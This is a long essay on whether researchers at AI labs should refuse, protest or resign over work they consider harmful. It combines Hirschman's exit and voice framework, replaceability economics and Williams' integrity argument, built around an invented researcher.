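# Refusing Harmful Work at One's Own AI Lab or Objecting from Within

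## The choices open to a researcher who thinks the work is harmful

Conscientious objection at an AI company occurs when staff refuse or criticise work they believe is harmful. A researcher at a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind who holds that belief has four main options. She can decline the particular task or project but keep her job (selective refusal), or leave, quietly or in public protest (exit). She can also argue against the work to colleagues and decision-makers (internal objection), or take the argument to outsiders in an open letter, interview or post (public objection). Internal and public objection are both forms of voice, the general term for trying to change an organisation's conduct by speaking up.

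People often combine these choices. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense and objected publicly by posting that she had done so on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies objected publicly that summer without leaving. They signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. DeepMind workers in Britain, who launched a bid to form a union in May, were considering "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work on core products, Fortune (2026) reported. Such a strike would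 combine selective refusal by many people with a collective demand.

Others try several options in turn. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began in January 2026 by looking for ways to stop Google selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security. According to his account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the campaign widened over the following months into an attempt to keep Google from signing a military contract without restrictions on use. The attempt failed, and he resigned and published the account.

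### What the objections are about

The best-known disputes concern military and surveillance uses. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage to help select targets. Thousands of staff signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compares that episode with Google's decision in 2026 to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", a version of what is usually called "all lawful use" wording. When news of the deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later reached about a thousand, but Google kept the contract. The contract included a statement that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons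 without appropriate human oversight, but experts found nothing in it that binds the Pentagon. Staff who object on these grounds may have no quarrel with the model itself. They object to the customer, and to being unable to see where a general-purpose system ends up after they improve it.

Objections to capabilities work, the research that makes AI systems more powerful, concern what the work produces. In 2026 they have centred on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. Companies define the term differently. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some include any case where a model helps make a better one, while others include only a fully autonomous loop. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that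 Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. OpenAI put the effort of AI agents in its research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, one that sets its own questions, by March 2028.

The fear is partly about speed and partly about control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI development accelerates as AI takes over more of it, because AI works so much faster than people do. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in July, called it "insane" to hand the process over entirely to a system that is not clearly aligned, meaning one whose aims do not reliably match its developers' intentions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is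 less alarmed and points out that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Two people on the same team can therefore agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it is dangerous or just a better tool.

A smaller group of disputes is about what a company publishes. In these, managers are accused of withholding or softening findings that would embarrass the firm, or of steering researchers towards questions with welcome answers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Selective refusal is a weak remedy for this kind of harm, because a researcher who keeps her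 name off a slanted paper still doesn't get the missing result to the regulators and readers who needed it.

Many of the people who run AI companies say that they fear the technology too, but they build it anyway. The usual explanation is that they are in a race. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma: AI may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals, and American labs fear losing the lead to China. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a different reason in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that society will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, points to mistrust between the labs and describes each company as founded to keep an earlier one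 from winning. His essay is half satire, but Anthropic's founders did come from OpenAI.

### Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks what happens when a firm, a party or a public service gets worse, and how its managers find out. Exit means that customers or members go elsewhere. Voice means that they try to change a bad state of affairs instead of escaping it, for example by complaining, petitioning or organising. Economists of the day mostly trusted exit, and Hirschman quoted Milton Friedman, who had deplored the "cumbrous political channels" through which parents had to influence schools. But managers learn from a run of departures only that something is wrong. They can learn what it is from a complaint, if somebody takes the trouble to make one and somebody else listens.

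Easy exit can weaken voice by drawing away the people most likely to protest. Those who care most about quality notice a decline early, and if they have a good alternative, they take it, leaving behind those least inclined to complain. Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who would otherwise have complained switched to lorries, and the railway, which had public funding, could manage without their revenue.

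Something like this happens at AI companies, where an unhappy researcher can usually find work at a rival. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported one former researcher's estimate that the company had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The figure fits Hirschman's pattern, but it is one ex-employee's estimate and doesn't show whether those who remained argued any less.

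The possibility of exit can also make voice stronger. A manager who knows that a critic might leave, and that her leaving would hurt, has a reason to listen that he would lack if she had nowhere to go, even if she never threatens to leave. Hirschman therefore did not want exit closed off. He thought voice worked best where people could leave but did not find it too easy or attractive to do so at the first sign of trouble. Loyalty, his third term, helps produce that condition. He meant an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave, so that she spends longer trying to put things right while her possible departure still gives managers a reason to listen.

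Hirschman saw that some things are impossible to exit fully. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town where the public school educates other children. A researcher who fears that her lab will cause a catastrophe is in an extreme version of that position, because after resigning she still lives in the world where the lab releases its models. Since resigning would not let her escape the danger, it has to be justified by what it changes or by what it spares her from doing.

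Selective refusal does not fit neatly into Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, because the researcher withdraws from one piece of work but stays in the organisation, perhaps to change it. Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between the two, and selective refusal probably belongs near it. Scholars have cited his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, tens of thousands of times but have rarely turned it into formal models, so it is safer to use it to identify mechanisms worth looking for than to predict which of them will have the most effect.

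### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about conscientious objection often confuse three questions: whether the work is harmful, whether refusing to do it would prevent the harm, and whether taking part is wrong even if refusing prevents nothing. The Google contract shows how different these questions are.

Whether the contract is harmful depends on facts about technology, law and the customer, and its opponents do not all object to the same harm. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously thought current language models were too slow and too large to run on a drone. He worried more about precedent, expecting that once companies had handed over general-purpose AI with few constraints, it would be hard to tighten the terms for more capable systems.

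Whether refusal would have prevented that harm depends on what others do. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had AI models on its classified networks without Google, and Google might well have had its contract without any particular employee. Even if all of this is true, it is no reason to think the contract is safe.

It does not settle whether working on Gemini was wrong, either. In the longer essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner wrote that once he saw that the restrictions were weaker than OpenAI's, he could not stay "in good conscience". That is a judgement about his own involvement, and it could be correct even if Google had replaced him the next morning. Someone else could share his view of the contract, agree that leaving would prevent nothing, and conclude that it is acceptable to stay and try to make the system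 a little safer. The two would disagree about complicity, the responsibility a person bears for contributing to a wrong that others commit, and no further information about the Pentagon would settle that disagreement.

### One researcher, four options

Lena, an invented researcher, has spent four years at a large AI lab. Her manager asks her to join a project in which the lab's current model will plan, run and evaluate the training experiments for its successor, while people read a weekly summary. She thinks the project is dangerous because nobody could catch a serious fault from the summary.

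She could decline and ask for other work. She would lose little pay at first, but if the project becomes the centre of the lab's research, she may miss out on promotions and interesting problems. Her manager, and perhaps her team, will know that she said no. If she gives no reason, he may assume she just prefers other tasks, and nobody will learn that she thinks the work is harmful. This is the easiest of the four options to undo, because she can still join the project three months later if the lab improves the oversight.

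Lena could instead write down her objection and send it to the people who approved the project. This takes time and uses up some goodwill, and she risks being wrong in front of people whose opinion she values. Her readers, and anyone they forward the document to, will know exactly what she thinks. She can later say that she has changed her mind, but the document will still exist under her name. How many people see it depends partly on the company. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

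The risk of objecting publicly can be slight or severe, depending on what Lena says. She risks very little by signing a petition that her own chief executive approves of; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". Criticising her employer by name is riskier. Turner did so on X while he still worked at DeepMind, calling the terms of the Pentagon deal "Shameful". If Lena describes the project itself, she may also break her confidentiality agreement. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic protested that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and The Hill noted that six of the thirteen withheld their names. Once Lena has spoken, rivals, regulators and future employers will all know her view,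 even if she later recants it, and her managers may stop telling her things.

If Lena leaves, she gives up her salary and any shares she has not yet earned, and she can no longer see what the lab is doing. She may also have to sign an agreement. The essay *OpenAI exodus* describes how OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to disparage the company or reveal that they had made the promise. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public. Lena can mostly choose who learns her reasons. If she resigns quietly, people may assume she left to further her career. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, announced his departure from Anthropic in his first tweet, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Alberto counted 140 million views by the following day. Another lab might well hire Lena, but it would be much harder for her to get back her old post, with the same access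 and the same trust from colleagues.

These differences affect the order in which Lena might try her options. Hirschman pointed out that a person can use voice and still exit later, but gives up her voice as a member once she leaves, and he concluded that exit will often come last. Lena could decline the project today, send her objection next week, and keep resignation in reserve. If she left first, she would mainly lose the chance to be heard inside the lab, since former employees can still speak publicly, as Turner's and Coxon's cases show. But the experiments will continue while her managers consider their reply. If the project is as dangerous as she believes and her objection fails after six months, the part she most wanted to stop may already be finished when she resigns.

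## The argument that someone else will do the work

If Lena declines the project, her manager may well tell her that refusing is pointless because somebody else will do the work. "Somebody else" can mean a colleague or new hire who takes over Lena's part, or it can mean a rival lab that carries out the same project. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so it helps to write the argument out:

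1. If Lena refuses, her lab will give the work to another person.
2. That person will do it about as well as she would, and about as soon.
3. If her lab slowed down or dropped the project all the same, a rival would get the same result.
4. The rival would get it about as soon, and would handle it no more safely.
5. So Lena's refusal averts little or no harm.

Premises 1 and 2 can support the conclusion on their own. If the lab replaces Lena perfectly, the project goes ahead as before, whatever rivals do. Premises 3 and 4 are a fallback for the case where her refusal does set the lab back. To resist the conclusion, Lena has to find some fault in each pair, but she need not show that any premise is wholly false. Her replacement may be slightly less capable or start slightly later, and if the work is dangerous enough, even a small setback to the project can matter a great deal. Even if the conclusion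 is true, it doesn't settle whether she may morally take part in harm she cannot prevent.

### How much harm one refusal averts

Much of the careful writing on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work a person declines, began as career advice for people who wanted to do good. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagined Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps a slightly less efficient worker who would save nine. Sophie's taking the job would then save one more life a week than her declining it, and this gap is her counterfactual difference. MacAskill used this point, along with three others about money, to argue that she would typically do more good by taking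 a lucrative job and donating much of her pay.

He then applied the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can donate more. Somebody would have filled the post anyway, and MacAskill saw no reason to think she would cause more carbon emissions than that person. Her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations. A harder case for him was a trader who speculates on wheat, because she would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. Even so, he thought her career could be justified if she did less damage than the replacement, or if her donations did far more good than her trades did harm.

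Neither case shows that harmful work is fine whenever someone else would do it. Much of the argument depends on Sophie's donations, and a researcher who keeps her salary can't use that part. MacAskill also assumed that the field is competitive and that the worker does no more harm than her replacement would. He acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than in his example.

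A short formula shows which facts matter. Let h be the harm that Lena's work would do, let r be the chance that the lab gives the work to someone else, and suppose that this person would be q times as effective as Lena and so do q times the harm. If she refuses, the expected harm is r × q × h. Her refusal therefore averts

h(1 − rq).

With h = 100, r = 0.9 and q = 0.9, the replacement is expected to do 81 units of harm, so refusing prevents 19. The same calculation applies to Sophie's charity job, with lives saved in place of harm, r = 1 and q = 0.9. The figures in the table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on who is refusing.

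| Who refuses | r | q | Harm averted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary engineer on a well-documented task | 0.98 | 0.97 | 5 |
| An experienced researcher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 |
| A scarce specialist | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70 |
| A careful researcher with a reckless replacement | 1 | 1.2 | −20 |

The specialist's refusal averts fourteen times as much harm as the engineer's. In the last row refusing makes things worse, because q measures harm and a more reckless replacement can do more of it. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis but deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have. Lena could put herself in that row only if she expected to work as Schindler did, or at least to make the project safer than her replacement would. If she would simply do the job well, her skill is a reason to refuse.

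The formula leaves out time. Suppose the project runs for two years, the harm builds up evenly, and the lab needs six months to find and train a replacement. The replacement then works for only three-quarters of the period, so the expected harm falls from 81 units to about 61, and refusing averts about 39 units instead of 19. This holds only if the harm accumulates with the work. If the harm comes from one finished result, such as a method that the lab can use indefinitely, a six-month gap may only postpone it.

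The effect of refusing also depends on what the replacement would otherwise have done. If the replacement would have done equally dangerous work at another lab, and nobody takes over that work, Lena's refusal also averts some harm there. Suppose that work would have done 40 units of harm. Since the lab has a 0.9 chance of finding a replacement, this adds 36 units to the original 19, for a total of 55. But if the lab moves the replacement from safety work that would have prevented 30 units of harm, this subtracts 27 from the original 19, for a total of minus 8. Lena may have a good idea which case is more likely, because people inside a lab can often guess who would get the job.

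Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the comparison between a person and her immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticised it for ignoring the "Iteration Effect": the replacement also leaves a job, somebody fills that one, and so on. Lena's lab might hire from a rival, the rival from a university, and the university from among graduates who would otherwise have gone into banking. In that case, banking loses a worker and the AI industry loses nobody. If the chain ends instead with an AI job that nobody fills, the industry has lost a researcher, though perhaps from a team Lena doesn't know.

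### What the labour market replaces

Nobody can follow every such chain, but economists can estimate where they end on average. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, examines how many extra jobs result when one person joins a field. The same model works in reverse when someone leaves. Workers become slightly scarcer and pay rises slightly, which draws other people in but also leads employers to hire fewer people.

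The result depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by one per cent. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows for the same rise. Treating both as positive numbers, the fall in employment for each worker who withdraws is

e_d / (e_d + e_s).

Suppose a field has 30,000 researchers, with an elasticity of labour demand (e_d) of 1 and an elasticity of labour supply (e_s) of 2. If 1,000 of them refuse to keep working in it, pay rises by about 1.1 per cent. The higher pay draws in about 667 people who were unwilling to do the work before, and employers end up with about 333 fewer researchers. Replacement is therefore partial, and the field loses about one worker for every three who withdraw.

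One objection is that no employer raises its pay because one person left. 80,000 Hours grants that most firms ignore tiny changes, but argues that some firm will be at the point where one more departure makes it reconsider. If 1,000 withdrawals remove 333 jobs, one withdrawal removes a third of a job in expectation. Most withdrawals change nothing, but each has a small chance of being the one that decides whether a change happens.

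The fraction varies widely between fields. If e_d and e_s are equal, half a job is lost. The loss is close to zero where a regulator or a training system caps the number of places and qualified people are queueing for them, because the next person in the queue takes the place. The loss is probably below a half in banking and consulting, whose workers can easily move to other industries and back. It may be between a half and one in the charity sector, where people care about the work and don't join or leave as pay changes. For highly specialised jobs the model may not apply, and the loss may be close to a whole job.

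AI labs probably contain several of these markets. A graduate who turns down one of a fixed number of junior places may have almost no effect on how many people the lab employs. A senior researcher who knows how to keep a very large training run from failing is harder to replace, and the graduates applying for junior places couldn't do her job. A lab might also be limited by computing power, and several teams may be waiting to use the hardware a departing researcher frees up. Her refusal would then change which experiments the lab ran more than how many.

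Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gave the same ratio but thought that many firms do not behave as the model assumes. He said the trading firm Jane Street, for example, hired everyone who was good enough instead of filling a set number of posts. A person who joins such a firm displaces nobody, so the firm has one fewer worker if that person declines. If AI labs hire their best researchers this way, r for those researchers is near zero.

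Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under Kuhn's post that the standard for "good enough" can change too. He argued that when people leave a field, an extra worker is worth more, and firms should slowly lower their standard. He expected the outcome to be much closer to ordinary supply and demand than Kuhn suggested. That seems right over several years. But over the few months in which a particular project succeeds or fails, a lab may well keep its standard and leave the post empty, and if it does lower the standard, it gets a weaker replacement.

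Todd, commenting on the same post, put the usual figure for a field between 0.2 and 0.8. The evidence doesn't justify much more precision. 80,000 Hours describes two studies of how many more nurses a hospital attracts when it raises pay. One estimated the elasticity at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If e_d is 1, those figures imply that a field loses between a fifth and nine-tenths of a worker when one withdraws. Nursing is a large and well-studied occupation, so an estimate for frontier AI research, where the workforce is small and changes every year, would deserve even less trust.

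The economic model also measures employment, but Lena cares about what the employees produce. A lab that loses a researcher can ask the others to work longer hours, and it can now also use AI. OpenAI, as mentioned earlier, already counts about three workdays by AI agents for each human workday. Economists have tended to assume that firms built on expertise can't easily replace their experts with machines, which would make e_d low. If AI agents change that, e_d rises and each refusal removes more human employment: with e_d = 4 and e_s = 2, the loss is two-thirds of a worker. But the loss of work may be much smaller than the loss of employment, since agents would do part of it. Lena's lab could give some of her tasks to the AI model whose oversight worries her, which might be more dangerous than giving them to a colleague.

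### Are leading AI researchers interchangeable?

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours retracted part of its early advice. It had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The organisation apologised for presenting a misleadingly simple view and for being slow to correct it. It still held that a person's true effect is usually smaller than their apparent direct effect, but denied that anyone can normally assume it is much smaller. It added that if replacement cancels half of a large harm, the remaining half is still a large harm.

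Its reasons fit the formula. An employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, which lowers r. Organisations often say that their second-choice candidate is much worse than their first, which lowers q. The replacement also gives up other work, with effects that are hard to trace. Together these reasons count heavily against premise 2 for research jobs. MacAskill could plausibly assume that one petrochemical engineer produces about as much carbon dioxide as another, because the amount depends largely on the company's plant and customers. A research team's output depends much more on who has the ideas.

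The history of AI offers some support for this. *What just happened?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI. A common example in such debates is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop this method, and companies used it to turn language models into popular assistants. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left a large grantmaker in 2025 to work on the intended character of Anthropic's models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he similarly conceded that the company's researchers had helped to accelerate capabilities in the past, citing the work of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on early GPT models.

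If a handful of people sped up the whole field, they were not fully replaceable, at least not straight away. But several groups were training language models, and someone else might have found the same methods a year later. The record is good evidence that some researchers have a low q over a period of months, but much weaker evidence about whether the same results would have appeared within five years.

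People who think researchers are largely interchangeable reply that the ordinary case is very different. They say that when a worried researcher quits, the lab hires someone slightly less competent and much less concerned about risk, so the work continues at nearly the same speed with fewer people to raise the alarm. This is the composition effect, which matters most to the case for staying. Their opponents answer that a researcher who leaves can spend the same effort opposing the lab from outside, which may do more good than staying. She is still just as easy to replace, but h(1 − rq) is only one part of what her refusal can achieve.

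*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* instead accepts that others will fill the jobs and hopes they will be worse at them. It would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs" than have organisations send them talented idealists. In the formula, this means lowering q. A single refusal barely does that, because the lab can turn to the next talented idealist. If a whole community stopped applying, the lab would have to look further down its list each time, and every refusal would avert more harm than it would alone. However, less talented staff may build a system more carelessly as well as more slowly, so q could still be high for harm even if it is low for capability.

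Pay gives some idea of how scarce the best people are. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, but offers even near that size would make no sense if Meta could easily fill the same posts with other applicants. Such offers go to only a few top people, however. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023, when its board briefly dismissed Altman, to about 1,700 within a year, even though it lost many of its safety researchers during that time. A company that can more than double its staff in a year can evidently replace most people who leave, but this growth doesn't show that it replaced any particular researcher with someone equally good.

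Labs rarely publish how long research posts stay empty, so Lena cannot look up the figure she most needs. 80,000 Hours suggests that applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Lena knows more than an outside applicant would, including how long the last vacancy on her team lasted, who could run the experiments tomorrow, and whether her manager approached three other people before her. If he did, and all three are free, her r is close to one. If he instead held the project from spring until she was available, premise 1 is doubtful.

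### What a rival lab can and cannot make up

Suppose that Lena's absence does reduce what her lab provides. For some kinds of work, rivals can fill the gap almost at once. The Pentagon already had several other suppliers of AI models when Google signed its contract. If rivals supplied 80 per cent of what Lena's lab no longer provided, only a fifth of the harm she averted there would stay averted, and the 19 units in the first example would shrink to just under 4. If the rivals were also more reckless, they could add more harm than her lab had removed.

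Research differs from a contract because a rival's result usually arrives later. Suppose Lena's lab would finish an automated research system in twelve months and its nearest rival would finish one in sixteen. Premise 3 is true in this example, since the rival will build the system even if her lab stops altogether, but the world will get it four months later than it otherwise would.

A smaller slowdown can still delay the first system. If a few refusals push Lena's lab from twelve months to thirteen, the rival doesn't make up the lost month, because it is still three months behind. A rival limits how much delay the leading lab can cause by stopping, but it doesn't cancel a delay shorter than the lead. At the second-place lab, the same refusals wouldn't change when the first system appears. They could only slightly extend the leader's lead, which might reduce the pressure on it to hurry. So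 the argument that "a rival will do it anyway" is weakest for staff at the leading lab, where the work may be most dangerous.

The four-month gain could also be larger or smaller. The rival may have been learning from the leader's papers and products, or raising money from investors who saw the leader succeed. Without that help it might need twenty months, and stopping would gain eight. But if the leader's researchers and customers moved to the rival when the leader stopped, the rival might need only fourteen months, and the gain would be two. We can therefore expect stopping to gain more time if the lab has been helping its competitors progress, and less if its staff could easily join them.

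One person's share of such a delay is small. Suppose the project needs fifty people for a year, and it loses 19 per cent of one person's work because Lena refuses. That is 0.38 per cent of the total effort, so if the finishing date slips in proportion, it slips by about a day and a half. It could slip by much more if Lena is the only person who understands some essential part, or not at all if the team is waiting for new chips.

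### What delay is worth

Whether a day and a half matters depends on what people would do with the time. Safety researchers could test the current model further, governments could write rules, and hospitals and power companies could improve their defences. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra month of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. Lena's day and a half would then lower it by about one in 22,000. With about eight billion people alive, that would save roughly 360,000 lives in expectation.

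Nobody should trust that number, since every input is a guess. If there were a tiny chance that Lena's refusal increased the danger, the same multiplication would make that risk look enormous too. But the example does show that a very short delay can change expected harm by a meaningful amount. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone therefore cannot dismiss a delay just because it is short. To dismiss it, she needs a reason to think that nobody would use the time, or that the delay itself would do harm.

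Delay postpones the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and some people who are ill now would not live to see a treatment. Carlsmith considers this and still thinks that even a purely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came at least a few years later and safety research had improved by then. This is an argument for a delay of years, so it is little help in judging a delay of two weeks.

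Delay could also create an "overhang". If developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving, whoever resumes may advance in one large jump, and society will have had less practice with the systems in between. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* includes this among the ways restraint could do more harm than good. In Lena's case the effect would be slight, because her lab would keep training and releasing models. The objection is much more serious for a plan in which every developer stops for three years and then resumes with no limit on speed.

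A delay may also hurt defenders more than attackers. This worry is behind Pachocki's argument that society needs powerful AI for defence. In the passage that Willison reproduced, Pachocki's examples were securing infrastructure, protecting against rogue agents in real time and inventing new protective measures. If Lena's project would produce those defences and attackers are not slowing down, a month's delay leaves society more exposed for that month. This reason applies to some projects far better than to others. It covers a system that finds and repairs faults in power-grid software, but less obviously covers one that designs more capable successors, unless the lab can say which defence it needs the successors for.

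### Whether one lab's restraint spreads

So far we have assumed that the rival finishes in sixteen months whatever Lena's lab does. But one lab's decision may change the other's, and this can matter more than the original lead. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all the leading labs will agree to a three-year pause. If Lena's lab carries on, the expected delay is 20 per cent of 36 months, or 7.2 months. If it stops, the delay is 36 months if the others agree and 4 months if they don't.

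Stopping might make an agreement more likely. A rival that races only because it fears losing would have one fewer competitor to fear, and a government may take the danger more seriously when a company gives up revenue over it. If the chance of an agreement rises to 30 per cent, the expected delay becomes 13.6 months, nearly double what it was. But a lab that has dropped out may have less influence over regulators and fewer dangerous findings to show them. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected delay is 5.6 months, less than if the lab had carried on. Whether stopping increases the expected delay therefore depends on a political judgement that nobody can make with much confidence.

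The main worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* are that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that restraint can unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Clumsy efforts can also cause a political backlash without improving safety. These are objections to particular ways of slowing down. They give a lab a reason to prefer an agreement that its rivals can verify, but they don't show that it should develop AI at full speed until it has one.

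Carlsmith thinks medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He warns that people can use this reasoning badly, for instance when they add that they want "to be part of the action". He believes a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to do what they are all now trying to do. He nevertheless joined Anthropic and does not think it should shut down on its own today, though he can imagine a time when it should drop out and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away.

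That position is coherent, but it becomes uncomfortable when several companies hold it. Four labs can each say truthfully that stopping alone would gain only a few months, because the other three would continue. Yet together the four are responsible for the entire race. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes a similar mismatch in finance. It quotes a writer called Allen, who claims more than three decades on Wall Street and says that everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the harm they caused. This doesn't refute MacAskill's claim that a single trader may do little harm beyond what her replacement would have done. Both claims can be true, in which case the field will go on doing damage that isn't counted in any individual's estimate of their own impact.

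Some decision theorists think that a person in this situation should consider how her choice is connected to other people's. If they reason as she does, her choice is evidence of what they will choose, and perhaps she should pick the policy she would want all of them to follow. For labs in a race, that seems to be stopping. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices do not depend on the kind of reasoning a cautious lab uses, so the cautious lab cannot count on them to hold back when it does.

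The reply is stronger for labs than for individual researchers. One determined developer can spoil a pause among companies, but Lena's refusal can make a difference even if the most reckless person in the industry wouldn't refuse. It is enough if a dozen colleagues with the same doubts and similar skills are each deciding whether to refuse. If each assumes that the others will do the work, her r looks high and nobody refuses, although the lab would have struggled to replace all twelve. Lena can only find out whether she is in this situation by talking to them. A private refusal won't influence rival labs, because they won't hear about it.

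## Responsibility when refusal does not prevent the harm

Suppose Lena asks around and finds that her manager was right. An equally good colleague can start on Monday, so r and q in the replaceability formula are both one, and her refusal would not prevent any of the harm. People who think acts are wrong only because of the difference they make will conclude that it isn't wrong for her to do the work. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what else could make it wrong.

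### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, which draws on his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but points out that if George declines, the laboratory will continue and the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research harder.

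According to utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, George should plainly take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that he should. He also described Jim, a traveller whom an army captain invites to shoot one prisoner so that nineteen others can go free. Williams was readier to accept that Jim should shoot, but he denied that this was obvious, whereas utilitarians have to say it is.

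He objected that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. They accept what he called negative responsibility, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains as the view that it makes no moral difference whether I bring about an outcome or merely fail to prevent it. On this view, if George refuses, he is as responsible for his rival's extra progress as he would be for his own.

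Williams connected this with integrity, which in his sense means acting from the convictions and projects one most deeply identifies with. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of these convictions. In a utilitarian calculation it is one preference among millions, and he must drop it whenever other people's plans, such as the laboratory's budget or the rival's ambition, make that the best option. Williams thought having to do so cuts a person off from his own actions.

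A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that George is being squeamish and that other people will suffer because he wants to feel clean. Williams answered that this charge adds no new fact to the case. Anyone who makes it is only urging George to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, and whether he should do that is the point in dispute. A utilitarian also can't excuse George by counting the guilt he would feel in the job, because if taking the job is right, the guilt is irrational. Williams compared it to the discomfort of a prejudiced majority who dislike living near a harmless minority. Utilitarians who count that discomfort may have to approve of removing the minority. If they discount it as irrational, they should discount George's guilt too.

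The consequentialist has a stronger argument on behalf of the people who may one day breathe the gas. They could fairly ask why George's relation to his own convictions mattered more than slowing the weapons programme. But George's taking the job slows the programme only if he, like Schindler, keeps doing less than his replacement would have, perhaps for years and under managers who want results.

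Even if Williams is right, integrity gives George a reason to refuse but doesn't show that the work is wrong. The rival has no scruples about the job, and he may be as committed to weapons research as George is opposed to it. So if Lena thinks the colleague who starts on Monday will also be doing wrong, she needs another argument.

### Glover on clean hands

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in his essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that most of us are reluctant to take it very seriously once we think about the cases in which people could use it. Yet it is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who thinks that moral decisions should depend on consequences.

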